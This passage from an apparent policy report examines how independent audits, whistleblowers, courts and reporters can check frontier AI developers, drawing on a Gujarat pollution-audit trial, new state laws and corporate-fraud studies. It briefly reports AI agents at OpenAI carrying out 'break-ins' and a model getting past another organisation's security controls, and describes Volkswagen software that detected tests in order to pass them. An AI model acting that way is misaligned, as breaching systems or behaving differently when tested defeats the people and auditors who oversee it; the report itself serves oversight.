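Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), almost entirely because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this drop, and capping the most extreme readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Gujarat's regulator kept its harshest penalties for those plants, so honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where an honest report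 could have led to a harsh penalty.

The trial tested the four parts as a package, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, though the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Repeat readings alone, for example, would do little while plants could still reward auditors known for leniency.

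Some false reporting continued even under the full package. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39 per cent of their particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat readings. Each year about 30 per cent of the plants in that group filed no audit report, some because they had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them.

### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson is that safeguards on paper are not enough. Gujarat already had rules on auditors' qualifications and certificates, a limit on repeat engagements and a penalty for false reports, which together make up most of what AI proposals now include. Auditors still made up readings, because plants could shop around for a lenient auditor and nobody repeated the measurements.

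AI audits are harder to re-check than pollution audits. A second engineer can hold a probe in the same chimney and get a comparable number. A second AI auditor could rerun a test, regrade transcripts, or confirm that the model tested was the one on sale. But no instrument measures whether the risk of catastrophe is "low", and two honest experts may disagree about it. An accuracy bonus would be dangerous for such judgements, because auditors would earn more by guessing what the second expert would say. A scheme for AI should probably re-check and reward only the parts of an audit that another team can repeat.

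AI auditors are also scarce, unlike the plant auditors in the trial. In the first year 42 firms audited the plants, and auditors offered more capacity under the new rules than the researchers could use. Few people have both the technical and governance knowledge that an AI audit needs, and developers often hire them away, as Fortune reports. The field is small enough that three METR employees co-wrote the paper by Brundage and colleagues that rates a METR review as AAL-1. AVERI, the institute behind the paper, has accepted donations from non-executive employees of frontier developers. None of this shows that anyone's judgement was biased, but a strict conflict-of-interest rule could disqualify a good part of the profession.

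Assigning auditors by lottery would remove the developer's power to dismiss an auditor after a harsh report, which is the power that matters most here. This holds even with only three or four auditors, when each would meet the same clients repeatedly. Developers would also have to be required to admit the auditor. A Gujarat plant that refused to file a report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, whereas most AI developers can still decline an audit.

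### Making auditors less dependent

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't pick whichever auditor accepts the easiest terms. METR's work at OpenAI shows the need for such standards, because METR accepted a narrow range of dates and questions. If a regulator published a standard contract, any narrower scope would be visible, and the developer would have to explain it.

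They call for urgent work on other ways to pay. A government could charge every large developer a levy and pay auditors from the proceeds, as the pool in Gujarat did. The sums are small relative to developers' revenue. A moderate-assurance (AAL-2) audit is estimated to start at $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer that only just meets the $500 million threshold in the state laws, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic.

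Insurers could also choose the auditor. According to Fortune, Brundage expects some insurers to demand audits before they cover AI companies or businesses that rely on AI. An insurer loses money if the auditor misses a fault, so it has good reason to pick a strict one. However, its losses stop at the policy limit, and in a catastrophe other people would bear most of the damage.

An auditor may also go easy on a company that might hire her. California's AB 1405, a new law on AI auditors, bars them from negotiating for or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it, according to a digest carried by CalMatters. A cooling-off period would extend such a ban for some time after the audit, and Brundage and colleagues want one for moves in both directions. This would make it harder to recruit auditors, who are already scarce, because a specialist who expects to want a developer's salary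 in two years might never become one. Paying auditors more would help. A cap on the share of an auditor's income from any one client would be hard to meet because there are so few clients, and an auditor with three equal clients gets a third of its income from each.

Liability would discourage lenient reports, but the damages may have to be large. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal by 40 percentage points. An honest harsh report would then cost the auditor an expected $400,000 in fees the next year. If a lenient report has a one in ten chance of being exposed, damages have to exceed $4 million to outweigh that loss. A small nonprofit couldn't afford that and might refuse the work. Assigning auditors independently would remove most of the expected loss, so much smaller damages would be enough.

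Somebody also has to inspect the auditors. In 2002, after the Enron scandal destroyed the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, the United States created a board to oversee company auditors. The board decides who may audit public companies, investigates those auditors and can fine them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the SEC wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. They knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed who chooses and pays the auditor.

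### Illinois's audit mandate

Illinois is the first US state to require audits of frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York law has an equivalent. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028.

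The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest form of pressure, but the developer can still replace an auditor whose report it dislikes. The act requires auditors to be competent and to disclose conflicts of interest, but it has no lottery, cooling-off period or re-checks.

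The act's rules on access are better. The auditor must receive everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including full versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. The audit covers the developer's compliance with its safety framework and with the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to check whether some of the company's public claims are true. The audit does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a separate section of the act.

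The full report goes to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Both offices can ask to see the report, but the act lets the developer make the same redactions. The attorney general might obtain the full text in an investigation. The legislature seems to have foreseen this, since the act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests.

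A critical audit report carries no automatic penalty, though it may give the attorney general grounds to sue. The penalty for violating the framework is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply to skipping the audit, so skipping it could be cheaper than having it done.

Lawmakers changed the bill after hearing from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others. They clarified the auditors' qualifications, added protection for proprietary information and moved the start from 2027 to 2028, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

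### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers each company is to have: internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from everyone else.

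The reports to the committee are the most useful part, because directors would hear directly from the auditor instead of relying on management's summary. But the accord leaves each company to arrange its own audit, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", although METR had already tested internal models at four of the six companies. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risk.

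Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both called the accord a start. It at least includes a promise from xAI, which was not among the developers in METR's Frontier Risk Report.

### OpenAI's requests and the bills in Congress and California

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web, developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another organisation's security controls. Developers would do this monitoring themselves, so the change would widen the law's coverage without adding an outside check. OpenAI has supported audits elsewhere. It backed the Illinois law, and in September it endorsed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls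 the September endorsement the company's first support for a federal audit mandate.

The strongest federal proposals would rely on government staff as well as private auditors. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three, none of which was law in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act, in the version OpenAI endorsed in September, would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits.

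The great advantage of approval before release over the Illinois audit is that the developer needs the checker's agreement, so it would have a reason to hand over evidence quickly. Under most other schemes, delay favours the company. But a model used only inside the company might never need approval, and evaluators working there would be better placed to notice it.

California has so far regulated auditors but let companies decide whether to hire one. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) covers two laws the governor signed on September 9. SB 813 sets up a system for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence. According to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, neither law yet requires developers to undergo an audit, and the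 registry need not be fully running until January 2029. A newer bill, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to model development, Washenko reported on December 7 in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

| Scheme | Who picks the auditor | Guaranteed access | Who gets the full report | What a bad result can lead to |
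|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Lottery run by researchers | Three visits a year to measure set pollutants | Plant and regulator | Fines, loss of utilities, closure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Everything reasonably necessary | Developer; the state gets a redacted copy | Lawsuit by the attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Developer | None | Committee of the company's board | Directors see that the company fixes the problem |
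| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government | Evaluators work inside the company | Government | Regulator can block the model |

### Objections

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for the largest developers, but the state pays too. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, enough to buy five to ten moderate-assurance audits. Illinois avoids this cost by charging large developers for running its act. It could use the same levy to pay auditors, which would be a fairly small change to the law and would make them much more independent.

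Developers also worry about leaks, with some reason, because an auditor who visits several rivals will learn things each would like to know about the others. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. Illinois lets developers require auditors to read documents on the premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. That protects secrets but weakens the audit, because an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding and a second team can't re-check it. A better compromise would be to keep the auditor's working papers in a locked room on site, where the developer can't alter them.

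Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A compliance audit mostly tests a developer against a framework that the developer wrote, so a vague framework is easy to pass. To counter this, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and widen the scope when something looks wrong. This would help, but it would also give a lenient auditor more discretion to overlook problems. That is another reason to have a second team repeat some of the work.

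The most serious objection to a state auditor is that a government that picks the auditor can go easy on its friends and harass its critics. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, a "MAGA bogeyman". Under these conditions, federal evaluators who criticised Anthropic or cleared a company close to the president would have trouble persuading people that politics played no part, even if they were right.

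Separating the powers would reduce this risk. In Gujarat the regulator received the reports and imposed the penalties, but the researchers ran the lottery, the auditors' pay came from money raised for the study, and engineering colleges repeated the readings. An AI scheme could divide the powers in the same way, assign qualified auditors by public lottery, and require every report to be published with its redactions marked. A hostile official could still influence which auditors qualify, but would find it much harder to choose who audits a particular company.

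## What have employees, courts and reporters brought to light?

Auditors always need someone to give them access, but employees already have it. An engineer who ran a safety test may know the result before the chief executive does, and if she takes it to a regulator or a reporter, the company can't redact it first.

Courts can force an unwilling leader to disclose evidence. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant emails and files and question witnesses under oath before trial. Judges can penalise a company that destroys or withholds documents, and a witness who lies risks prosecution for perjury. A letter from a politician has much less force. Congressman Greg Casar asked OpenAI in August 2026 for the logs of its agents' break-ins. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) told Altman, "You have failed to release the logs". Casar couldn't issue a subpoena because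 his party was in the minority.

A secret is much more likely to come out when many people know it. Suppose 20 employees know about a concealed test result, and each has a 5 per cent chance of disclosing it in any year. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 64 per cent, against 14 per cent if only three people know. If a colleague's dismissal halved each person's chance of disclosing it, the 64 per cent would drop to 40. These numbers are invented, and they assume that employees act independently, whereas real employees influence each other.

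### OpenAI's exit agreements

For years OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), which summarises an investigation by the news site Vox, reports that people who didn't sign promptly faced losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Vox's Kelsey Piper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, wrote that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement broke it. In a leaked message to staff, Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the equity provision dated from 2019.

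Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, which left him free to criticise the company. His refusal also put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Altman apologised the day after Vox's first story, in May 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening". Four days later Vox published leaked documents, including incorporation papers from April 2023 that Altman had signed, as Business Insider reported. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that he did know. That reading goes slightly beyond what a signature shows, since chief executives sign many long documents without reading them closely. Still, reporters had publicly compared a claim of his with a dated document, which the directors who dismissed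 him never did.

Within about a week of the first story, OpenAI dropped the provision and said it would release former employees from the agreements. Jacob Hilton, one of those former employees, credited the company for this but warned that staff "may still fear other forms of retaliation", such as dismissal or a lawsuit, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. In June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for better protection. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

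Anonymous whistleblowers also complained to the SEC, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, asked OpenAI how it protected whistleblowers and handled conflicts of interest.

The leak probably worked so quickly because OpenAI couldn't plausibly dispute the text of its own standard documents and could fix the problem without delaying a product.

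### The memos about Altman's honesty

Memos that Ilya Sutskever sent OpenAI's directors in 2023 contributed to Altman's brief dismissal. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described them in The New Yorker, along with notes by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". According to the extract in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, Sutskever seemed worried in one memo about entrusting the technology to someone who "just tells people what they want to hear". Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, took the memos as confirmation of what they already believed.

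Sutskever's memos were about two and a half years old by then. Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, so whatever he wrote while working there took more than five years to reach the public.

The article changed very little. Altman kept his job, and the following month he defended his honesty under oath. But the article gave outsiders a better idea of what information the directors had when they acted.

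Both men later founded rival AI companies, which is some reason for caution. But they wrote this material while still at OpenAI, when they could have lost their jobs for complaining about Altman. The memos are still accusations by colleagues, and colleagues also compete for influence. Readers also depend on which extracts the reporters chose. A leaker can choose which documents to hand over, but can't easily alter a 2023 memo if the directors who received it still have copies.

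### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024. He alleged that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had betrayed a shared plan to keep it a nonprofit and had enriched themselves. The case went to a three-week trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026.

Some of the most useful evidence concerned executives' financial interests. Musk's lawyers highlighted OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has a financial stake, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. These included the payments company Stripe, the chipmaker Cerebras and the fusion energy company Helion, whose board Altman had chaired until recently. A letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026), citing disclosures in the case, adds that Brockman, OpenAI's president, has stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a share of Altman's family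 fund. A board that relied on Brockman to challenge Altman would want to know about those interests.

The committee's letter also cites a press report that Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, in which he had invested $375 million of his own money in 2021. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Owning such stakes isn't misconduct, and Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, said Altman had been open about them. The usual safeguard is for people with no stake to review the deal. OpenAI's new board reportedly set up an audit committee to do that but published no details, and the House committee asked for its records.

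Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from Sutskever, Toner and Murati. McCauley also testified about Altman's dismissal. Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." OpenAI called the lawsuit sour grapes and said Musk wanted to slow down a competitor of xAI, the AI company he launched in 2023, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

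On May 18 the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing OpenAI. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. The jury did not decide the merits of Musk's complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested that a factual finding about dates would be hard to overturn.

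The verdict does not establish whether the witnesses' testimony about Altman was true. But the public did get sworn accounts of events that the WilmerHale review had examined in private, as well as Murati's account of the deployment safety board.

The prospect of a lawsuit can also discourage employees from leaving written records that a court could later order their company to produce. According to the press report in the committee's letter, some OpenAI employees avoided a Slack channel about the Helion proposal because they worried their messages might end up in court.

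### The October 2026 dismissals

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company initially said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

A week later, the three researchers published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership and safety oversight groups. OpenAI responded the next morning that "a thorough investigation" had found clear violations (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), but didn't say exactly what the researchers had done.

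Press reports give some possible details. OpenAI suspected that someone had leaked model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

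Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other developers on promises to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni says OpenAI told him it had lost trust in him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two other critics of the company (2026). Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes.

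No court or board has published a finding on any of this. OpenAI may have evidence it can't release without spreading the secret further. It also had reason to worry about security, because police had recently arrested another of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The two accounts may also conflict less than they seem to, since a company can object to how somebody talked to METR without objecting to the fact that he did. But if the Signal messages are gone, neither side can easily show what was in them.

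Similar disputes came before this one. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He says that sharing what he did was normal practice there, an account Zvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. In early 2026 the company fired a safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

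### What this means for auditors

Auditors rely on conversations like the ones in dispute, and METR talked to staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Korbak was a point of contact for one of the outside evaluators, and Greenblatt helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, other employees can't see them. They know only that colleagues who dealt with outside safety groups lost their jobs over sensitive information. A cautious employee will now refer an auditor's harder questions to the legal department, and the auditor will get a formal company statement instead of the frank answer she might have had. An AAL-2 audit, which relies partly on staff interviews, would then have less independent evidence than its label suggests.

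Employees may also be the only people who can tell an auditor what the company has left out. A September letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI "may have limited an independent audit" of the Hugging Face incident. Some of what METR had agreed not to examine, such as how OpenAI staff handled the warnings, came out through the press. Twenty House Democrats, citing The New York Times, wrote in October that two employees had warned executives months before the attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin reports that the lawmakers also said OpenAI's August 31 reply to Casar hadn't mentioned those warnings.

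The lawmakers asked what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. A clause in the audit contract would be more useful than a promise. It could name the staff who may talk to the auditor, the subjects they may cover and the channel they should use, and forbid the company to punish anyone for an honest answer within those limits. The channel should keep records, so that OpenAI could prove a real leak and employees could prove they had followed the rules. The auditor should also learn of any dismissals among the people she interviewed, and be free to publish the number.

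### Whom the law protects

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An ordinary engineer or a contractor who discovers a problem is not covered, though general California law protects employees who report lawbreaking to the government or a manager.

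| Law | Who qualifies | What they can report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | In force since January 2026 |
| EU whistleblower directive | Staff, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | Internal channels, authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
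| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI employees, and contractors in the newer version | Substantial and specific danger to public health, safety or national security, or lawbreaking | Managers and federal authorities, including Congress | Bill |

SB 53 works better against a dishonest leader than its narrow wording suggests. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk is a violation, so a covered employee can report it without showing that a catastrophe is likely. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors and officers every quarter, withholding each report from anyone accused in it. This could give a board evidence that hasn't gone through the chief executive, if staff trust the channel enough to use it.

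The law also makes retaliation easier for an employee to prove. Once she shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. She still has to show that link, and an employer can usually point to some other complaint about her work.

In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened a secure online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if desired. Legal protection against retaliation followed in August 2026. Employees in the United States, including most staff at the largest American developers, can also use the tool to reach a regulator with real powers, but they would probably struggle to use European employment rules against an American employer.

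Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The protections have a better chance of a vote there because Congress treats the defence bill as one it has to pass. Congress had passed neither version by late August. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so the defence bill is probably still the easier route.

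The federal bill would mainly fill the gap for risky conduct that breaks no law. Suppose a safety researcher in California believes that rushed testing has left a model able to cause a $200 million power failure. If nobody is likely to get hurt, the damage is far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, and the company may have broken no rule if its framework doesn't say how long testing should take. The researcher could lose her job for reporting it to the state. The federal bill would protect her if she reasonably believed the danger was "substantial and specific." Sayidali and colleagues point out that government employees have worked under this test for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe for a report to be protected. They name New York as an exception among the states, most of which protect only reports of lawbreaking.

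A broader standard would also protect some employees who raise mistaken alarms. That seems an acceptable drawback, since they would be reporting to officials who can check their concerns, and the bill wouldn't require those officials to agree.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill includes private auditors among the recipients of protected reports. SB 53 may protect an employee who tells California's attorney general that a test result is false, but it does not protect one who tells an auditor such as METR. Lawmakers could fix this by adding auditors to the permitted recipients, at least where the developer has already given them access to confidential material.

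### Luck, delay and motive

The Musk trial might easily never have happened. Few people can afford to sue a company valued at $852 billion, and Goldman quotes a Fortune colleague who had expected Musk to settle at the last minute. The judge said after the verdict that the evidence on the deadline was strong enough for her to dismiss the case on the spot. If she had dismissed it on that ground before the trial, the public would have heard much less of the testimony.

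Delay matters more for AI than for most products because developers replace their leading models within months. The equity provision lasted about five years, and Sutskever's memos took half that time to come out. With delays that long, a false claim about a model's safety could come to light after customers have stopped using the model. Some insiders do seem to get quick results. When a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning of existential risk from AI, the message went viral, and Amodei then published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Lau and colleagues report this sequence, but it doesn't prove that the resignation caused the essay. A resignation also gives outsiders an informed opinion, but not necessarily evidence they can check.

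Musk competes with OpenAI and wanted the court to remove Altman from its board, so his lawyers chose evidence that hurt Altman. This is less of a problem for documents than for recollections. Testimony is also more convincing when it does little to help the witness's own cause, as when Murati criticized Altman, whom she had wanted to keep as chief executive.

Companies can also use court powers against their critics. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the small nonprofit Encode, which worked on SB 53, accused OpenAI of intimidation in October 2025. He said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about the law. Kwon responded that OpenAI had legitimate questions about who was funding Encode, which had supported Musk's side in the lawsuit. Whatever OpenAI intended,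 a small organisation that has to hire lawyers and hand over its messages will be more reluctant to criticise a developer again.

Confidential settlements can keep a case out of public view. An employee who believes a developer fired her for raising a safety problem may reasonably prefer money now to years in court, and the developer will usually ask for silence in return. Such a deal generally can't stop her from reporting to a government agency, but it can keep her story from auditors, reporters and colleagues with the same concern. An auditor could ask each developer how many settlements it has signed with safety staff and require it to waive the silence clauses for the audit. A company would find it awkward to refuse, and the auditor could decide from the number alone whether to look further.

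## How were dishonest executives caught in other industries?

No court has found that the head of a frontier developer lied about safety, so the AI industry has no proven case yet that shows which checks catch a leader who does. Other industries have a much longer record of corporate fraud, and three economists have studied who exposed it.

### Who exposes fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at US companies with at least $750 million in assets, including Enron and WorldCom. The cases come from 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004. Among other filters, the paper excludes cases that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, since small settlements often mean a weak case. Almost all of the companies settled without admitting anything, so some of the cases may have been negligence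 or honest mistakes.

The economists read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first revealed the problem. In 64 cases the company itself revealed it, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short-sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% | 13.9% |
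| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| News media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities regulator (SEC) | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 11.2% | 7.6% |

The short-sellers' figure is the least certain. They openly exposed only five frauds, and the economists credited them with 17 more because bets against those companies had risen sharply just before the frauds were revealed.

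Auditors and the SEC, the two groups with a legal duty to look for this kind of problem, together exposed 26 frauds, the same number as employees. Dyck and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to access, because an employee may come across a fraud during ordinary work, while an outsider has to look for it.

People who exposed fraud often suffered for it at work. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud soon lost the client, compared with about 15 per cent of auditors at companies where somebody else exposed it. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

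Financial rewards seem to have helped expose fraud. People who report fraud against the US government can collect 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers, and such claims are most common in health care. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 per cent in others, and frivolous lawsuits were no more common there. A 2002 law that protected whistleblowers' jobs had no visible effect, as employees' share of cases fell from 18 to 13 per cent afterwards. The number of cases is small, but the results are a reason to doubt AI whistleblower laws that offer protection without a reward. The SEC has run its own reward programme since 2011, but an AI company's employee could use it only if a false safety claim also broke securities law.

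Auditors exposed 6 per cent of the corporate frauds that came to light before 2002 and 24 per cent afterwards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002, took the choice of auditor away from management and gave it to independent directors. It also changed several other things, so economists couldn't tell which reform caused the increase.

### How much fraud nobody finds

All of those frauds were discovered, so they don't show how many others went undetected. The collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, gave the economists a way to estimate that number. Andersen had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting for it, according to Brundage and colleagues, so it was sometimes checking work it had helped to design. When Enron failed in late 2001, suspicion fell on all of Andersen's clients, about a fifth of large listed US companies. They had to find new auditors,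 while reporters and short-sellers searched their accounts for similar frauds.

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Suppose investigators found fraud at three in every 100 former Andersen clients and at one in every 100 other companies. If the two groups were equally dishonest, and the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients found every fraud, ordinary scrutiny would catch one fraud in three.

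They estimate that 33 per cent of frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent, and that about one large listed company in ten commits securities fraud in a given year.

The assumption that Andersen's clients were no worse than anyone else's held up fairly well. They did not look significantly worse than other companies on any of eight measures of actual or likely misconduct before the collapse, and the gap in detection largely disappeared after 2003. If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, the true detection rate is lower than the estimated third. But the estimate relies heavily on corrected accounts, and a nervous new auditor may demand corrections that a calmer one would not, which would make ordinary scrutiny look worse than it is. A broader measure based on shareholder lawsuits gave a detection rate of 47 per cent.

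Even using that higher figure, about half of the frauds went unnoticed at companies that had a compulsory audit every year. Most frontier developers don't yet have a compulsory annual safety audit.

### Volkswagen

Starting in 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States and said they met the legal limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants. Before selling a model, it had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its test results and a signed statement. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) ran a parallel process. Both regulators approved the cars based on what Volkswagen's employees told them, according to facts the company later agreed on with the Department of Justice.

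Volkswagen's cars passed the laboratory tests because its engineers wrote software that recognised them. Regulators had published the exact driving pattern that cars had to follow on rollers, and when the software detected that pattern, it turned the pollution controls fully on. A later version also checked whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that in normal driving, when the controls were reduced, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. The EPA also spot-checked a few dozen vehicles a year in a laboratory and found nothing wrong.

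Engineers had objected as early as 2006. They took their objections to a supervisor, who decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012 engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road and wearing out their exhaust systems. They explained this in a document to two supervisors, who each told them to destroy the document.

Road tests finally exposed Volkswagen's cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, had hired engineers at West Virginia University to test two Volkswagens and a BMW, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. In ordinary driving, the BMW mostly met the emissions limit, while the Volkswagens far exceeded it. The researchers were not looking for fraud, and they didn't need Volkswagen's permission to test its cars.

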